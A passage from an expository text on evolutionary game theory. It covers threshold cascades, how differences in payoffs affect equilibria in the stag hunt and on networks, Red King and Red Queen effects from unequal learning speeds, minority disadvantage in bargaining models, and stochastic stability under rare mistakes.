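One person matters this much because the first crowd's threshold curve runs almost exactly along the diagonal. At every stage, only one more person is ready to join than has already joined, so a single gap in the thresholds stops the process. Granovetter also calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with these thresholds, about half of them end with one rioter or none.

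This fragility partly depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so more predictable. In the altered crowd, for instance, one person who joined on impulse would bring the number of rioters to two and restart the cascade.

### The same average hunter, a different outcome

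To see what a smoother spread of thresholds does in the stag hunt, suppose that each hunter gets a personal bonus $\theta$ from hunting hare, whatever the others do, with a negative bonus for hunters who dislike hare. Stag is then the better choice when $6x - 4 > \theta$, so the threshold is $(4+\theta)/6$. If the bonuses follow a normal distribution with mean zero, changing the standard deviation changes the spread of thresholds but keeps their average at 2/3.

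| Standard deviation of thresholds | Tipping point | Stag share at the high equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 72.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.15 | 78.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.18 | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| 0.19 | none | none |

In every row there is also a low equilibrium, at which almost everyone hunts hare. As the hunters become more diverse, the tipping point rises and the high equilibrium falls, until they meet at a stag share of 89.5% and disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. It happens where the threshold curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so that $F(x) = x$ and $F'(x) = 1$ at the same point. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, those two conditions become

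$$\sigma = \phi(z), \qquad \mu = \Phi(z) - z\,\phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. Setting $\mu = 2/3$ gives $z \approx 1.252$ and $\sigma \approx 0.182$. In payoffs, that is a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in the bonus.

Near the critical point the dynamics are approximately

$$\dot x \approx 1.25\,(0.182 - \sigma) - 3.4\,(x - 0.895)^2.$$

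If $\sigma$ is below 0.182, the right-hand side is zero at two values of $x$, the tipping point and the high equilibrium. If $\sigma$ is above 0.182, the right-hand side is negative for every nearby $x$, and stag hunting declines.

At the critical spread, about 3% of hunters have thresholds above 1 and hunt hare even if everyone else hunts stag. This lowers the share hunting stag below the thresholds of a few more hunters, who then switch to hare too. When thresholds vary less, the switching soon stops. At a standard deviation of 0.19, it continues until almost everyone hunts hare, but it starts slowly. If everyone begins by hunting stag and all hunters update once per round, 85% still hunt stag after ten rounds, and fewer than 2% do after seventeen. Making the hunters more alike again would not reverse the collapse, because the low equilibrium is stable at every smaller spread.

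Diversity can also start a cascade. In a crowd of 100 with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, Granovetter found that the number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation grows, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of 12.2. With normal thresholds, growing diversity removes the high equilibrium if the average threshold is above one half, as in the stag hunt, and the low equilibrium if it is below, as in the riot. Hare is risk-dominant for the average hunter when the average threshold is above one half, so in both cases the surviving equilibrium is risk-dominant for the average agent. More diversity then makes that equilibrium less extreme. At a standard deviation of 0.5, about 15% of hunters hunt stag.

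### When the total is enough to predict the path

The equation $\dot x = F(x) - x$ records how many agents hunt stag but not which ones. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, worked out when this is enough. In their model, all agents reconsider at the same rate, and each then switches to its own best reply. Let $s_\tau$ be the share of hunters with threshold $\tau$ who currently hunt stag. It changes according to

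$$\dot s_\tau = B_\tau(x) - s_\tau,$$

where $B_\tau(x)$ is 1 if $\tau$ is below $x$ and 0 if it is above. Averaged over all hunters, $B_\tau(x)$ becomes $F(x)$ and $s_\tau$ becomes $x$, which gives back the equation for the total.

Ely and Sandholm proved this for any finite number of actions, provided payoffs vary smoothly enough across the population that a small change in behaviour changes only a few agents' best replies. Two populations with the same total then follow the same aggregate path, even if the keenest stag hunters are hunting stag in one and hare in the other. If the total is at an equilibrium but the wrong hunters are hunting stag, the total stays constant while hunters switch to their best replies, and the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. Ely and Sandholm also showed that an equilibrium is stable for the full distribution of types and actions exactly when it is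 stable for the total.

If the bonuses follow a logistic distribution with scale $T$, then $F(x) = x$ is also the equation for quantal response equilibria in a population of identical hunters with exploration rate $T$. We therefore cannot tell from totals at equilibrium whether the hunters have fixed, different tastes or all choose noisily in the same way.

The result depends on everyone reconsidering at the same rate. Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, studied rules under which agents with more to gain switch sooner, and showed that one then generally needs to know the joint distribution of types and actions, not just the total. The same is true for replicator dynamics and other forms of imitation, because the speed of imitation depends on payoffs.

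In Zusai's example, agents decide whether to join a platform. Each agent who joins gets $(49x-1)/20$, where $x$ is the share that joins, and each agent who stays out gets a personal amount $v$ between 0 and 3. The share of agents whose personal amount is at most $v$ is $\sqrt{1+v}-1$. The share that joins has stable equilibria at 0 and 25%, with a tipping point at 20%. At the 25% equilibrium, each member gets 0.5625, and the members are the quarter of agents who would get the least by staying out.

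Zusai starts membership at 25%, its level at a stable equilibrium, but the initial members are the quarter of agents who would get most by staying out. If everyone reconsiders at the same rate, membership stays at 25% while outsiders who gain by joining replace these members. If agents instead switch at a rate equal to the cube of their gain, members leave at a rate of at least 3.4, because each gains at least 1.5 by leaving. Outsiders join at a rate of at most 0.18, because none gains more than 0.5625 by joining. Membership drops below 20% before enough outsiders join, and in Zusai's simulation it keeps falling towards zero, the other stable equilibrium.

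The 25% equilibrium is still stable under both rules because the example is a potential game. Under the second rule, though, a population counts as close to that equilibrium only if roughly the right agents are members. Someone who knows every payoff and the exact switching rule, but has data only on total membership, could therefore predict the wrong equilibrium.

Zusai (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, extends the analysis to agents with different decision rules, and to games in which payoffs depend on who takes an action as well as how many do. Zusai (2018) refines the definition of stability by requiring a stable equilibrium to withstand lasting differences in payoffs between agents.

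### When differences leave only one equilibrium

In the stag hunt, enough diversity left a single equilibrium. More generally, there is only one equilibrium if the density of thresholds is below 1 everywhere. This density is the slope of $F$, so the curve always rises more slowly than the diagonal and can meet it only once. The density of a normal distribution peaks at about $0.4/\sigma$, so a standard deviation above 0.4 guarantees a single equilibrium whatever the average threshold is. A smaller standard deviation is often enough; with an average of 2/3, 0.182 was sufficient.

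Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (1999), in *Ruling out multiplicity and indeterminacy*, studied an economy in which workers choose between farming and manufacturing at the start of their working lives. Manufacturing becomes more productive as more people work in it, and some workers are better at it than others. Workers look ahead, so expecting manufacturing to grow can make it grow. The paper holds one steady state fixed and varies how widely productivity is spread around it. When workers are similar enough, there are several steady states, and even from the same starting point several expectations about the future can prove correct. With an intermediate spread, there are still several steady states, but the alternative paths near the fixed one are no longer arbitrarily close together. With a wide enough spread, only one steady state remains, and only one path leads to it from any starting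 point. Herrendorf and colleagues conclude that models with a single representative agent exaggerate how common multiple equilibria are.

Ciccone and Costain (2002), in *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, accept the result for choices between two actions but question how far it extends. They separate the effects of extreme and moderate differences. Extreme differences give almost everyone an action that is best whatever the others do. This always leaves one equilibrium, but hardly anyone still has a coordination problem. Moderate differences spread out the points at which agents switch, so the population responds more smoothly than any one member does. This smoothing alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium, because if the number of agents who respond to others stays the same, lowering the density of thresholds in one place raises it somewhere else. If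 agents can choose any amount of an activity, with no upper or lower limit, differences between them can strengthen the feedback as well as weaken it.

Differences can also produce a unique equilibrium in another way. Ciccone and Costain report that Morris and Shin identified two sufficient conditions in games where agents have imperfect information: a large amount of independent variation, or a small amount of highly correlated variation. The first is the case described above. For the second, suppose every hunter gets the same bonus from hare, but each observes it with a small private error. A hunter who is indifferent between stag and hare cannot tell whether its own estimate is high or low compared with everyone else's. When the errors are very small, it therefore considers every possible share of stag hunters about equally likely, and on average expects half to hunt stag. Hunting stag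 is then better only if $6 \times \tfrac12 - 4 > \theta$, so the bonus must be below −1. With the original payoffs the bonus is zero, so everyone hunts hare. Tiny differences are enough here because they concern what agents know about each other. The argument requires agents to reason about one another's estimates, so it doesn't apply directly to learners that respond only to their own rewards.

### Two groups that keep their own conventions

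Differences between agents can also add equilibria. If half of a population has a threshold of 1/3 and the other half has a threshold of 2/3, then $F(x)$ is 0 below 1/3, one half between 1/3 and 2/3, and 1 above 2/3. It meets the diagonal at 0, one half and 1, and all three points are stable equilibria. If everyone had the average threshold of one half, only 0 and 1 would be stable.

These thresholds apply to the battle of the sexes when the football fans and the ballet fans belong to one population and anyone can meet anyone. Neary studied this kind of game, in which two groups prefer different actions and each agent must use the same action with everyone. *Competing Conventions with Costly Acquisition of Information* (Rozzi, 2021) describes three states in which learning can settle in Neary's model: everyone uses the first group's favourite, everyone uses the second group's, or each group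 keeps its own.

With payoffs of 10 for meeting at one's favourite place and 5 for meeting at the other, each group can keep its own convention if it makes up between one third and two thirds of the population. If 70% are football fans, the ballet fans do better by going to football too. When the groups are equal in size, each person meets someone at their favourite place half the time and gets 5 on average. If everyone went to football, ballet fans would still get 5 and football fans would get 10. But a ballet fan who switched alone would get only 2.5, so the split persists.

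Stronger preferences make the split easier to sustain. Rozzi reports that when agents occasionally make mistakes, the split lasts longest in Neary's model if both groups have strong enough preferences, or if neither group is large enough to dominate. Counting the mistakes needed to leave each state shows that, for large groups of equal size, the split outlasts the shared conventions when an agent's favourite is worth more than three times the alternative.

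In Rozzi's own model, agents can give up some payoff to find out which group their partner belongs to. If they must give up too much, Neary's results stand. If they must give up only a little, the split disappears in the long run. Agents then use their own group's favourite when they meet each other, and in meetings between groups they all use the favourite of the larger group or the one with stronger preferences. With equal groups and the payoffs above, the average payoff is 8.75 before subtracting what agents give up for information, compared with 7.5 under a single shared convention and 5 under the split.

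The split is consistent with the argument for uniqueness, because the outcome depends on where the thresholds lie as well as how far they spread. Suppose that thresholds are normally distributed around 1/3 in one group and 2/3 in the other. As people within each group become more diverse, the coexistence of conventions first disappears and eventually returns. While the standard deviation within each group is below about 0.10, the split and the two shared conventions are all stable equilibria. Between 0.10 and 0.36, the split is unstable and the population ends near one of the shared conventions. Above 0.36, only one equilibrium remains, with half the population at each place.

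### Players who respond only to their neighbours

So far every agent has responded to the whole population. Granovetter considered what happens if people give more weight to their friends. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not normally join a riot that 48 of 100 people have joined. But if 20 people in the crowd are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and this person counts each friend twice, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendships can also block a cascade. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, Granovetter found that for most patterns of friendship the most common result was a single rioter.

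In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) give every player on a network its own payoff matrix for a choice between two actions. On its turn, each player picks the action with the higher total payoff and uses it with all its neighbours. Players fall into only three kinds, however much their payoffs vary. Coordinators take an action when enough of their neighbours do, as in the stag hunt. Anti-coordinators avoid an action when enough of their neighbours take it, as in hawk-dove. Stubborn players have one action that is best whatever their neighbours do.

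Cao and colleagues also show that a majority rule can replace individual thresholds if some players are given extra neighbours who never change their action. For example, a hunter with three neighbours and a threshold of 2/3 switches to stag only if all three hunt stag. If the hunter has a fourth neighbour who always hunts hare, following the majority leads to the same behaviour. The new game has the same equilibria and follows the same path.

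Such a network may have no equilibrium in which every player sticks to one action. One does exist if no coordinator is linked to an anti-coordinator, and under some other conditions in which enough neighbours are of suitable kinds. But Cao and colleagues prove that there is almost certainly none if coordinators, anti-coordinators and stubborn players of both sorts are scattered at random over a large, sparse network. Their proof relies on a small cluster that is almost sure to appear somewhere in a large enough random network. In it, an anti-coordinator has three neighbours: two stubborn players with opposite actions, and a coordinator with no other neighbours. The coordinator copies the anti-coordinator, the anti-coordinator then switches to differ from the coordinator, and the two never settle. The switching may involve very few players, though, so the population's overall behaviour can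 be nearly constant even when there is no equilibrium.

For that reason, Cao and colleagues also derive approximate equations for the share of each kind of player using each action. When there are few links between coordinators and anti-coordinators, these equations have stable states in which all coordinators typically use the same action. With many such links, the shares can cycle, but only if the number of these links exceeds $2\sqrt{K_C K_A}$, where $K_C$ is the number of links among coordinators and $K_A$ the number among anti-coordinators. In simulations with 1,000 players, the equations predicted the direction of change well and usually predicted the final shares. The simplest version of the equations treats every threshold as one half and became less accurate as thresholds varied more, so individual differences within the three kinds of player still matter.

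The starting point matters less when players see only some of their neighbours. Cao and colleagues studied games with all three kinds of player in which, at each update, a player observes each neighbour with some probability below 1. Whatever actions the players start with, the process has the same long-run pattern, either one equilibrium or a stable distribution of behaviour. In their simulations, networks that reached different equilibria from different starting points when players observed every neighbour reached the same distribution when observation was partial. These simulations ran for a million steps, about a thousand updates per player, so the starting point could still determine behaviour over a shorter period.

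## Does the faster or the slower learner get its preferred outcome?

When both populations in the battle of the sexes learn equally fast, the separatrix is the line $x+y=1$, where $x$ and $y$ are the shares of row and column agents who choose football. If one population learns faster, the separatrix bends, and some starting points that led to one side's preferred outcome now lead to the other's. Whether the faster or the slower side gains depends on the game.

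### How unequal speeds move the boundary

Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the learning speeds of the row and column populations. The replicator equations become

$$\dot x = \beta_1\,x(1-x)(15y-5), \qquad \dot y = \beta_2\,y(1-y)(15x-10).$$

The mixed equilibrium stays at $x = 2/3$, $y = 1/3$, because both rates of change are still zero there. The Jacobian at that point is

$$J = \frac{10}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta_1 \\ \beta_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

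with eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac{10}{3}\sqrt{\beta_1\beta_2}$. The point is therefore a saddle, and the separatrix passes through it in the direction that belongs to the negative eigenvalue. Its slope there is

$$-\sqrt{\beta_2/\beta_1}.$$

The slope of the boundary is −1 when both populations learn at the same speed, −1/2 when row agents learn four times as fast as column agents, and −1/10 when they learn a hundred times as fast. As the row agents' relative speed grows without limit, the boundary approaches the horizontal line $y = 1/3$, where only the column population's starting point determines which equilibrium is reached.

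The linear approximation holds only near the mixed equilibrium. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating gives the whole boundary:

$$\Big[\tfrac{27}{4}\,x^2(1-x)\Big]^{\beta_2} = \Big[\tfrac{27}{4}\,y(1-y)^2\Big]^{\beta_1},$$

with $x$ and $y$ on opposite sides of their equilibrium shares. At any finite speeds, the curve still ends in the corners $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so it bends instead of turning as a straight line. Suppose that 40% of row agents and 50% of column agents start at football. At equal speeds both populations end at ballet, because the shares add up to less than 1. If row agents learn more than about 2.6 times as fast, both end at football.

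When row agents learn far faster, they settle on their best reply before the column population has moved noticeably. They choose football if more than a third of column agents start out choosing it, and the column agents slowly follow. If every starting share is equally likely, the row agents therefore get football, their favourite, with probability 2/3. The same advantage goes to column agents when they are the faster side. A moderate difference in speed has a smaller effect. With an eightfold difference, the faster side gets its favourite from about 60% of starting points.

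### Why the slower side wins in a demand game

Now suppose two populations divide 10 units of a good. Each agent demands 4 or 6. If two agents both demand 6, neither gets anything because their demands exceed the total.

| | Demand 4 | Demand 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Demand 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two strict equilibria, one side demands 6 and the other 4. Let $x$ and $y$ now be the shares that demand 6. A row agent expects $6(1-y)$ from demanding 6 and a certain 4 from demanding 4, so demanding 6 is better only when $y < 1/3$. The equations are

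$$\dot x = \beta_1\,x(1-x)(2-6y), \qquad \dot y = \beta_2\,y(1-y)(2-6x).$$

The separatrix passes through $(1/3, 1/3)$ with slope $+\sqrt{\beta_2/\beta_1}$, and it also becomes horizontal as row agents become faster. A very fast row population therefore gets the 6 only if fewer than a third of column agents start by demanding it. With uniformly random starts, this happens with probability 1/3, so the slower column population gets the 6 with probability 2/3.

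An agent insists when it chooses the action that belongs to its favourite equilibrium, and yields when it chooses the other. Let $h$ be the share of each population that insists at the mixed equilibrium, which is 2/3 in the battle of the sexes and 1/3 in the demand game. If one population starts above $h$ and the other below, the first gets its favourite equilibrium whatever their speeds. Speed matters only if both start on the same side of $h$. If both start above $h$, both move towards yielding, and the faster population loses because it falls below $h$ first. If both start below $h$, both move towards insisting, and the faster population wins because it rises above $h$ first.

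In the demand game, both sides insist too much at 4/9 of starting points and both yield too much at 1/9. In the battle of the sexes, these fractions are reversed. A much faster side therefore gets its preferred outcome with probability $h$, which is above one half exactly when insisting is the better reply to an opponent equally likely to insist or yield.

| Game | Payoff from insisting at even odds | Payoff from yielding at even odds | Chance that a much faster side gets its favourite |
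|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes, 10 or 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| Demand 4 or 6 | 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Demand 2 or 8 | 4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Hawk-dove, prize 2, loss 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

These probabilities depend on every starting share being equally likely. If the slow side's initial share of 6-demands is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, the fast side gets the 6 with probability 2/3, so the advantage moves from the slow side to the fast side.

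In the limit of a large speed difference, only the fast side's payoffs affect the outcome, because they determine its reply to the slow side's starting behaviour. If the fast side valued 6 units at 10 points and 4 units at 4, it would demand 6 unless more than 60% of its opponents did too, and so would usually get the 6. Under replicator dynamics, payoffs also affect speed. Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying its $\beta$ by ten, so the side with more at stake adapts faster and, in the original demand game, is more likely to end up with the 4.

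In the stag hunt with two roles, both sides prefer the stag equilibrium, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Unequal learning speeds still change which starting points lead to it. About 26% of starting points lead to stag when the speeds are equal, and a third do when one side is very slow.

### The Red King and the Red Queen

*The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) studies how two species in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both, come to divide the gains. It concludes that the slower-evolving species is likely to get more, because it cannot change quickly and so can commit to threats. A companion article with the same title adds that population structure magnifies this advantage. Biologists had usually assumed that fast evolution helps a species, which they call the Red Queen effect.

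O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares slow learning to throwing away the steering wheel in Thomas Schelling's example of two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The analogy works only for a population that starts by insisting on its preferred outcome, because slow learning commits a population to whatever it was doing at the start. If it was yielding, a faster partner will take advantage.

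The payoffs in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model make this condition precise. Each species gets 2 at its favourite equilibrium and 1 at the other's. If both insist they get nothing, and if both yield they get $k$ each, with $k$ between 0 and 2. Insisting is then better when the share of the other species that insists is below

$$h = \frac{2-k}{3-k}.$$

At $k = 3/2$ this is 1/3, as in the demand game, and at $k = 1/2$ it is 3/5. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) report in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that Bergstrom and Lachmann found a larger basin for the slower species' preferred equilibrium when $k$ is above 1, and for the faster species' when $k$ is below 1. Veller and colleagues regard the game as a true mutualism only when $k$ is below 1, because only then do both species prefer either equilibrium to a mismatch. The claim that evolving slowly is an advantage in mutualisms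 is therefore too broad, even for the model it came from.

The advantage can also shift from the slower species to the faster one when more individuals interact at once. In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013), each member of a group drawn from two species receives a benefit of 2 if at least one member is generous, and the generous members share a cost of 1. With two players, this is Bergstrom and Lachmann's game with $k = 3/2$, and the preferred equilibrium of a species that evolves at one eighth of its partner's speed has the larger basin of attraction. With 20 players, the faster species' preferred equilibrium has the larger basin. Being selfish is usually safe in a large group because someone else will probably be generous. The selfish share at the mixed equilibrium therefore rises from 33% with two players to about 94% with 20, and the limiting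 chance that the faster species ends up selfish rises with it.

Rewards for cooperation have the opposite effect. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) adds such a reward to the 20-player game. As the reward grows, the share of selfish players at the mixed equilibrium falls below one half, and the advantage passes to the slower species. In the two-player game, where selfish players are already a minority at the mixed equilibrium, rewards only strengthen the slower species' advantage.

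Gao and colleagues also gave the two species different rewards or different numbers of partners, and found that either difference could reverse the advantage. Such differences make the basins unequal even when both species evolve at the same speed, so that, for example, the species with the smaller reward for cooperating is more likely to become the free rider. Gokhale and Traulsen and Gao and colleagues all measure advantage by the size of a basin, and Gao and colleagues explicitly use that size as a probability. This is justified only if evolution is equally likely to start anywhere.

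### When populations are finite

Basin sizes show which equilibrium learning reaches first, but Veller and colleagues also studied which one lasts. They used the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce one at a time. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Occasional mutations can move a population from one equilibrium to the other.

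Veller and colleagues varied four factors that can make a species evolve faster in this model, changing one at a time. Selection strength is how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. The table shows which side had the advantage after 50 generations (short run) and after 50,000 (long run).

| Source of faster evolution | $k=1/2$, short run | $k=1/2$, long run | $k=3/2$, short run | $k=3/2$, long run |
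|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | faster | neither | slower | neither |
| More mutation | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Stronger selection | faster | slower | slower | faster |
| Larger population | faster | slower | slower | faster |

The short-run results agree with the basins of attraction under replicator dynamics. In the long run, differences in generation time and mutation rate cancel out, because the species with more mutants leads the pair into an equilibrium more often than the other species does, but also leads it out more often.

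The other two rows reverse because moving between equilibria requires one species to first make a switch that lowers its own payoff. Weak selection makes such a switch more likely to spread, so the slower species is more likely to make it. When $k$ is large, the easiest route passes through the state where both yield. The species at its favourite equilibrium must start yielding, which lowers its payoff from 2 to $k$, so the slower species loses its favourite more often. When $k$ is small, the easiest route passes through the state where both insist. The species at its less favoured equilibrium starts insisting, which lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, and its partner then yields, so the slower species benefits.

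When selection is strong, the time to reach this long-run pattern grows exponentially with population size. Veller and colleagues therefore conclude that large populations under strong selection will in practice reach one equilibrium and stay there. With the parameter values they used, small populations of about 50 reach the long-run pattern after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations.

### Minorities as fast learners

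A difference in speed can also arise between people who learn in the same way. If a minority makes up 20% of a community and people meet at random, 80% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, while 20% of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Behaviour towards the other group therefore affects a minority member's payoff four times as much as a majority member's, and under replicator dynamics the minority's behaviour towards the majority changes about four times as fast as the majority's behaviour towards the minority.

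*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) simulates how group size affects outcomes in a demand game with three possible demands, 4, 5 and 6. Agents recognise each other's group and can make different demands of each. No agent is prejudiced, and the groups differ only in size. When the groups are equal in size, nearly 60% of runs end with both groups demanding 5 of each other, and the rest divide evenly between the two unequal outcomes. When the minority is 1% of the population, about 62% of runs end with the minority demanding 4 and the majority 6, and fewer than 7% end the other way round.

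Bruner also found the reverse in the battle of the sexes, where a minority of 5% got its preferred meeting place in over 64% of runs. Each member of such a minority meets majority members 19 times as often as each majority member meets minority members. With the payoffs used above, the exact boundary for a nineteenfold difference in learning speed puts 63% of starting points on the side that leads to the minority's preferred place.

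In Bruner's demand game, the minority's disadvantage persists even when people prefer to meet their own group, because that preference reduces both groups' outside meetings in the same proportion. The learning rule has more influence on the disadvantage. If a fixed fraction of each group switches to its best reply in every period, both groups adjust at the same rate and the disadvantage disappears. It returns if the same number of people in each group revise, since that is a larger fraction of the minority.

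O'Connor tested the effect with a different kind of learner, in groups of 10 to 100 agents. Each agent remembers its most recent encounters with each group and plays a best reply to them. Minority members update their memories of the majority more often, so they still adapt faster. The minority tends to end up with less when the low demand is 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10. When the low demand is 1 or 2, the minority has a slight advantage, though most runs end in equal division. The minority also has a small advantage when there are nine possible demands.

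Under replicator dynamics, the minority's chance of being disadvantaged has an upper limit, but in O'Connor's simulations with a low demand of 4.5, disadvantage becomes almost certain as the minority shrinks. The starting points probably explain much of this difference. O'Connor's agents choose their first demands at random, so each demand starts with a share of about a third. Against that mix, demanding 4.5 earns 4.5 on average, demanding 5 earns 3.3 and demanding 5.5 earns 1.8, so a fast-learning minority will nearly always choose the lowest demand. Bruner's starting mixes are uniformly random, and in many of them a higher demand does better.

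Several plausible additions to O'Connor's model make the minority's position worse. If agents are risk-averse, the small but certain share becomes more attractive, and the minority ends up disadvantaged even when the low demand is 2. With O'Connor's utility function, the slow side's limiting chance of getting the 6 in the two-demand game above rises from 67% to 83%. The minority also learns to give way if agents are inclined to make high demands when they first meet the other group. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, the majority got more in 20% of runs without this inclination and in about 85% of runs with the inclination at its maximum. Existing norms that favour the majority have a similar effect.

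Amadae and Watts (2022) examined first moves more systematically in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, using 200 agents in the hawk-dove game. When agents began by playing the mixed equilibrium, the majority tended to become the hawks if fighting did a lot of harm, and the minority did if it did little. The switch came where the mixed equilibrium was half hawks, which matches the rule for $h$. The pattern was much the same when they sampled evenly from all possible first-move probabilities.

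Other first moves changed the result. If everyone opened as a hawk, the majority won at almost every cost of fighting, and if everyone opened as a dove, the minority did. When agents expected even odds and opened with their best reply, the pattern reversed over most of the range of costs, with the minority winning when the cost was fairly high and the majority winning when it was fairly low. Amadae and Watts also found that either group could improve its chances by opening more aggressively, and that if both did so equally, the majority usually gained more.

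Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, questions whether we can learn much about real discrimination from such models. Feiten argues that none of the defenses others have offered strongly supports the models in their present form. These defenses are the models' structural similarity to society, empirical confirmation, and the value of showing how something could happen. Bruner claims that group size alone can produce a disadvantage, not that it causes most real cases. O'Connor goes further and argues that an effect found in such different models should be taken seriously as a possible influence on real bargaining.

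In the robustness tests, a difference in responsiveness affects the outcome under many learning rules, which supports O'Connor. The tests give less support to the claim that minorities in particular lose, because whether the faster or the slower learner benefits depends on payoffs, attitudes to risk and first moves. Applying the model to a workplace would require evidence on all three. If the mechanism does operate there, reducing prejudice may not be enough to remove the disadvantage, as Bruner points out. In the Nautilus interview *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor instead recommends explicit social rules that prevent inequity from mattering.

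## Which equilibrium lasts when agents occasionally make mistakes?

As the stag hunt showed, rare mistakes eventually move a population out of any equilibrium, but the population may spend far more time at one equilibrium than at the others. That equilibrium can depend on how the agents differ and what kind of mistakes they make.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose ten hunters play the stag hunt from the first section, in which stag is the better choice when more than 2/3 of the population hunts stag. In each round, every hunter looks at how many of the ten hunted stag in the previous round. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the hunter plays the best reply to that number, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it makes a mistake and does the opposite. This process is a Markov chain, because the probabilities for the next round depend only on how many hunters hunt stag in the current one.

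Stag is the best reply if at least seven hunters chose it in the previous round. A group hunting stag therefore switches to hare only when four or more hunters err in the same round, and a group hunting hare switches to stag only when seven or more do. When mistakes are rare, a path between two states that requires $c$ mistakes has a probability roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^c$, so the escape from an equilibrium that requires the fewest mistakes is much more likely than any other. Here the probability of the most likely escape is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^4$ from stag and $\varepsilon^7$ from hare.

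Because mistakes can lead from any state to any other, the share of time the chain spends in each state settles at the same value wherever it started. These shares form the stationary distribution. If hunters err 10% of the time, a group hunting stag has a 1.3% chance of switching to hare in any round, while a group hunting hare has about a one in 110,000 chance of switching to stag. Stag is then the best reply in only 0.07% of rounds. If hunters err 1% of the time, stag is the best reply in fewer than one round in a million, although a group that starts out hunting stag takes half a million rounds on average to switch. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, stag's share of the time shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{7-4} = \varepsilon^3$. Hare is stochastically stable because its share stays positive in this limit.

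The same count works for any population of $N$ identical agents who choose between two actions, A and B. If A is the better choice when more than a share $\tau$ of the population uses it, moving the population from A to B takes about $(1-\tau)N$ mistakes, and moving it from B to A takes about $\tau N$. A is therefore stochastically stable if $\tau$ is below one half, the same condition that makes A risk-dominant. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) established this result for symmetric two-action games. H. Peyton Young reached it the same year with a different model, in which agents respond to a random sample of recent play.

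These models assume that every mistake is equally likely, no matter how much it lowers the agent's payoff. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) put most of the noise into learning. Their agents abandon an action when its payoff, which is partly luck, falls below a fixed aspiration level. They then copy a randomly chosen member of the population, and very rarely make an error in copying. One such error is enough to introduce hare into a population of stag hunters. Hare can then take over if a run of bad luck leads the others to abandon stag and copy agents who hunt hare.

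In this model, which action lasts depends on how often agents abandon each one at every possible mix of the two. In a large population, the action that lasts is the one whose probability of being abandoned has the lower average logarithm across those mixes. Logarithms give great weight to probabilities near zero, which favours an equilibrium where agents almost never abandon their action. For example, suppose the chance of abandoning an action falls by ten percentage points for each extra point of payoff. In the stag hunt, stag then lasts if hunters who get the full 10 points abandon it 0.5% of the time, but hare lasts if they abandon it 1% of the time. Binmore and Samuelson conclude that risk dominance deserves some suspicion as a selection criterion even in symmetric two-action games.

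### Two players with different stakes

The rule governing agents' mistakes matters even more when the agents differ in role. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) analysed two-action coordination games between two unlike sides. The following payoffs fit that analysis.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.7, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.6 |

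The row player does better with A if the column player chooses A with probability above 0.3. The column player's threshold is 0.6. The row player prefers to meet at A and the column player prefers to meet at B, as in the battle of the sexes.

The first case has a single player in each role, and one of them, picked at random, reconsiders in each round. Under logit choice, the probability of a mistake is roughly $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$, where the loss is the payoff the player gives up and $T$ is the exploration rate. Paths are now compared by the sum of these losses. One mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, because the other player's best reply is then to switch too. At A, a mistake loses the row player 0.7 and the column player 0.4, so the smallest loss that leads out is 0.4. At B, the losses are 0.3 and 0.6, so the smallest is 0.3. A is therefore harder to leave and is stochastically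 stable. At $T = 0.05$, the pair spends about seven times as long at A as at B.

Multiplying all of the row player's payoffs by 3 leaves its threshold at 0.3 and its best replies unchanged. But its losses rise to 2.1 at A and 0.9 at B, so the column player has the smaller loss at both equilibria. Leaving A still requires a loss of 0.4, while leaving B now requires a loss of 0.6. B becomes stochastically stable, and at $T = 0.05$ the pair spends about 55 times as long there as at A.

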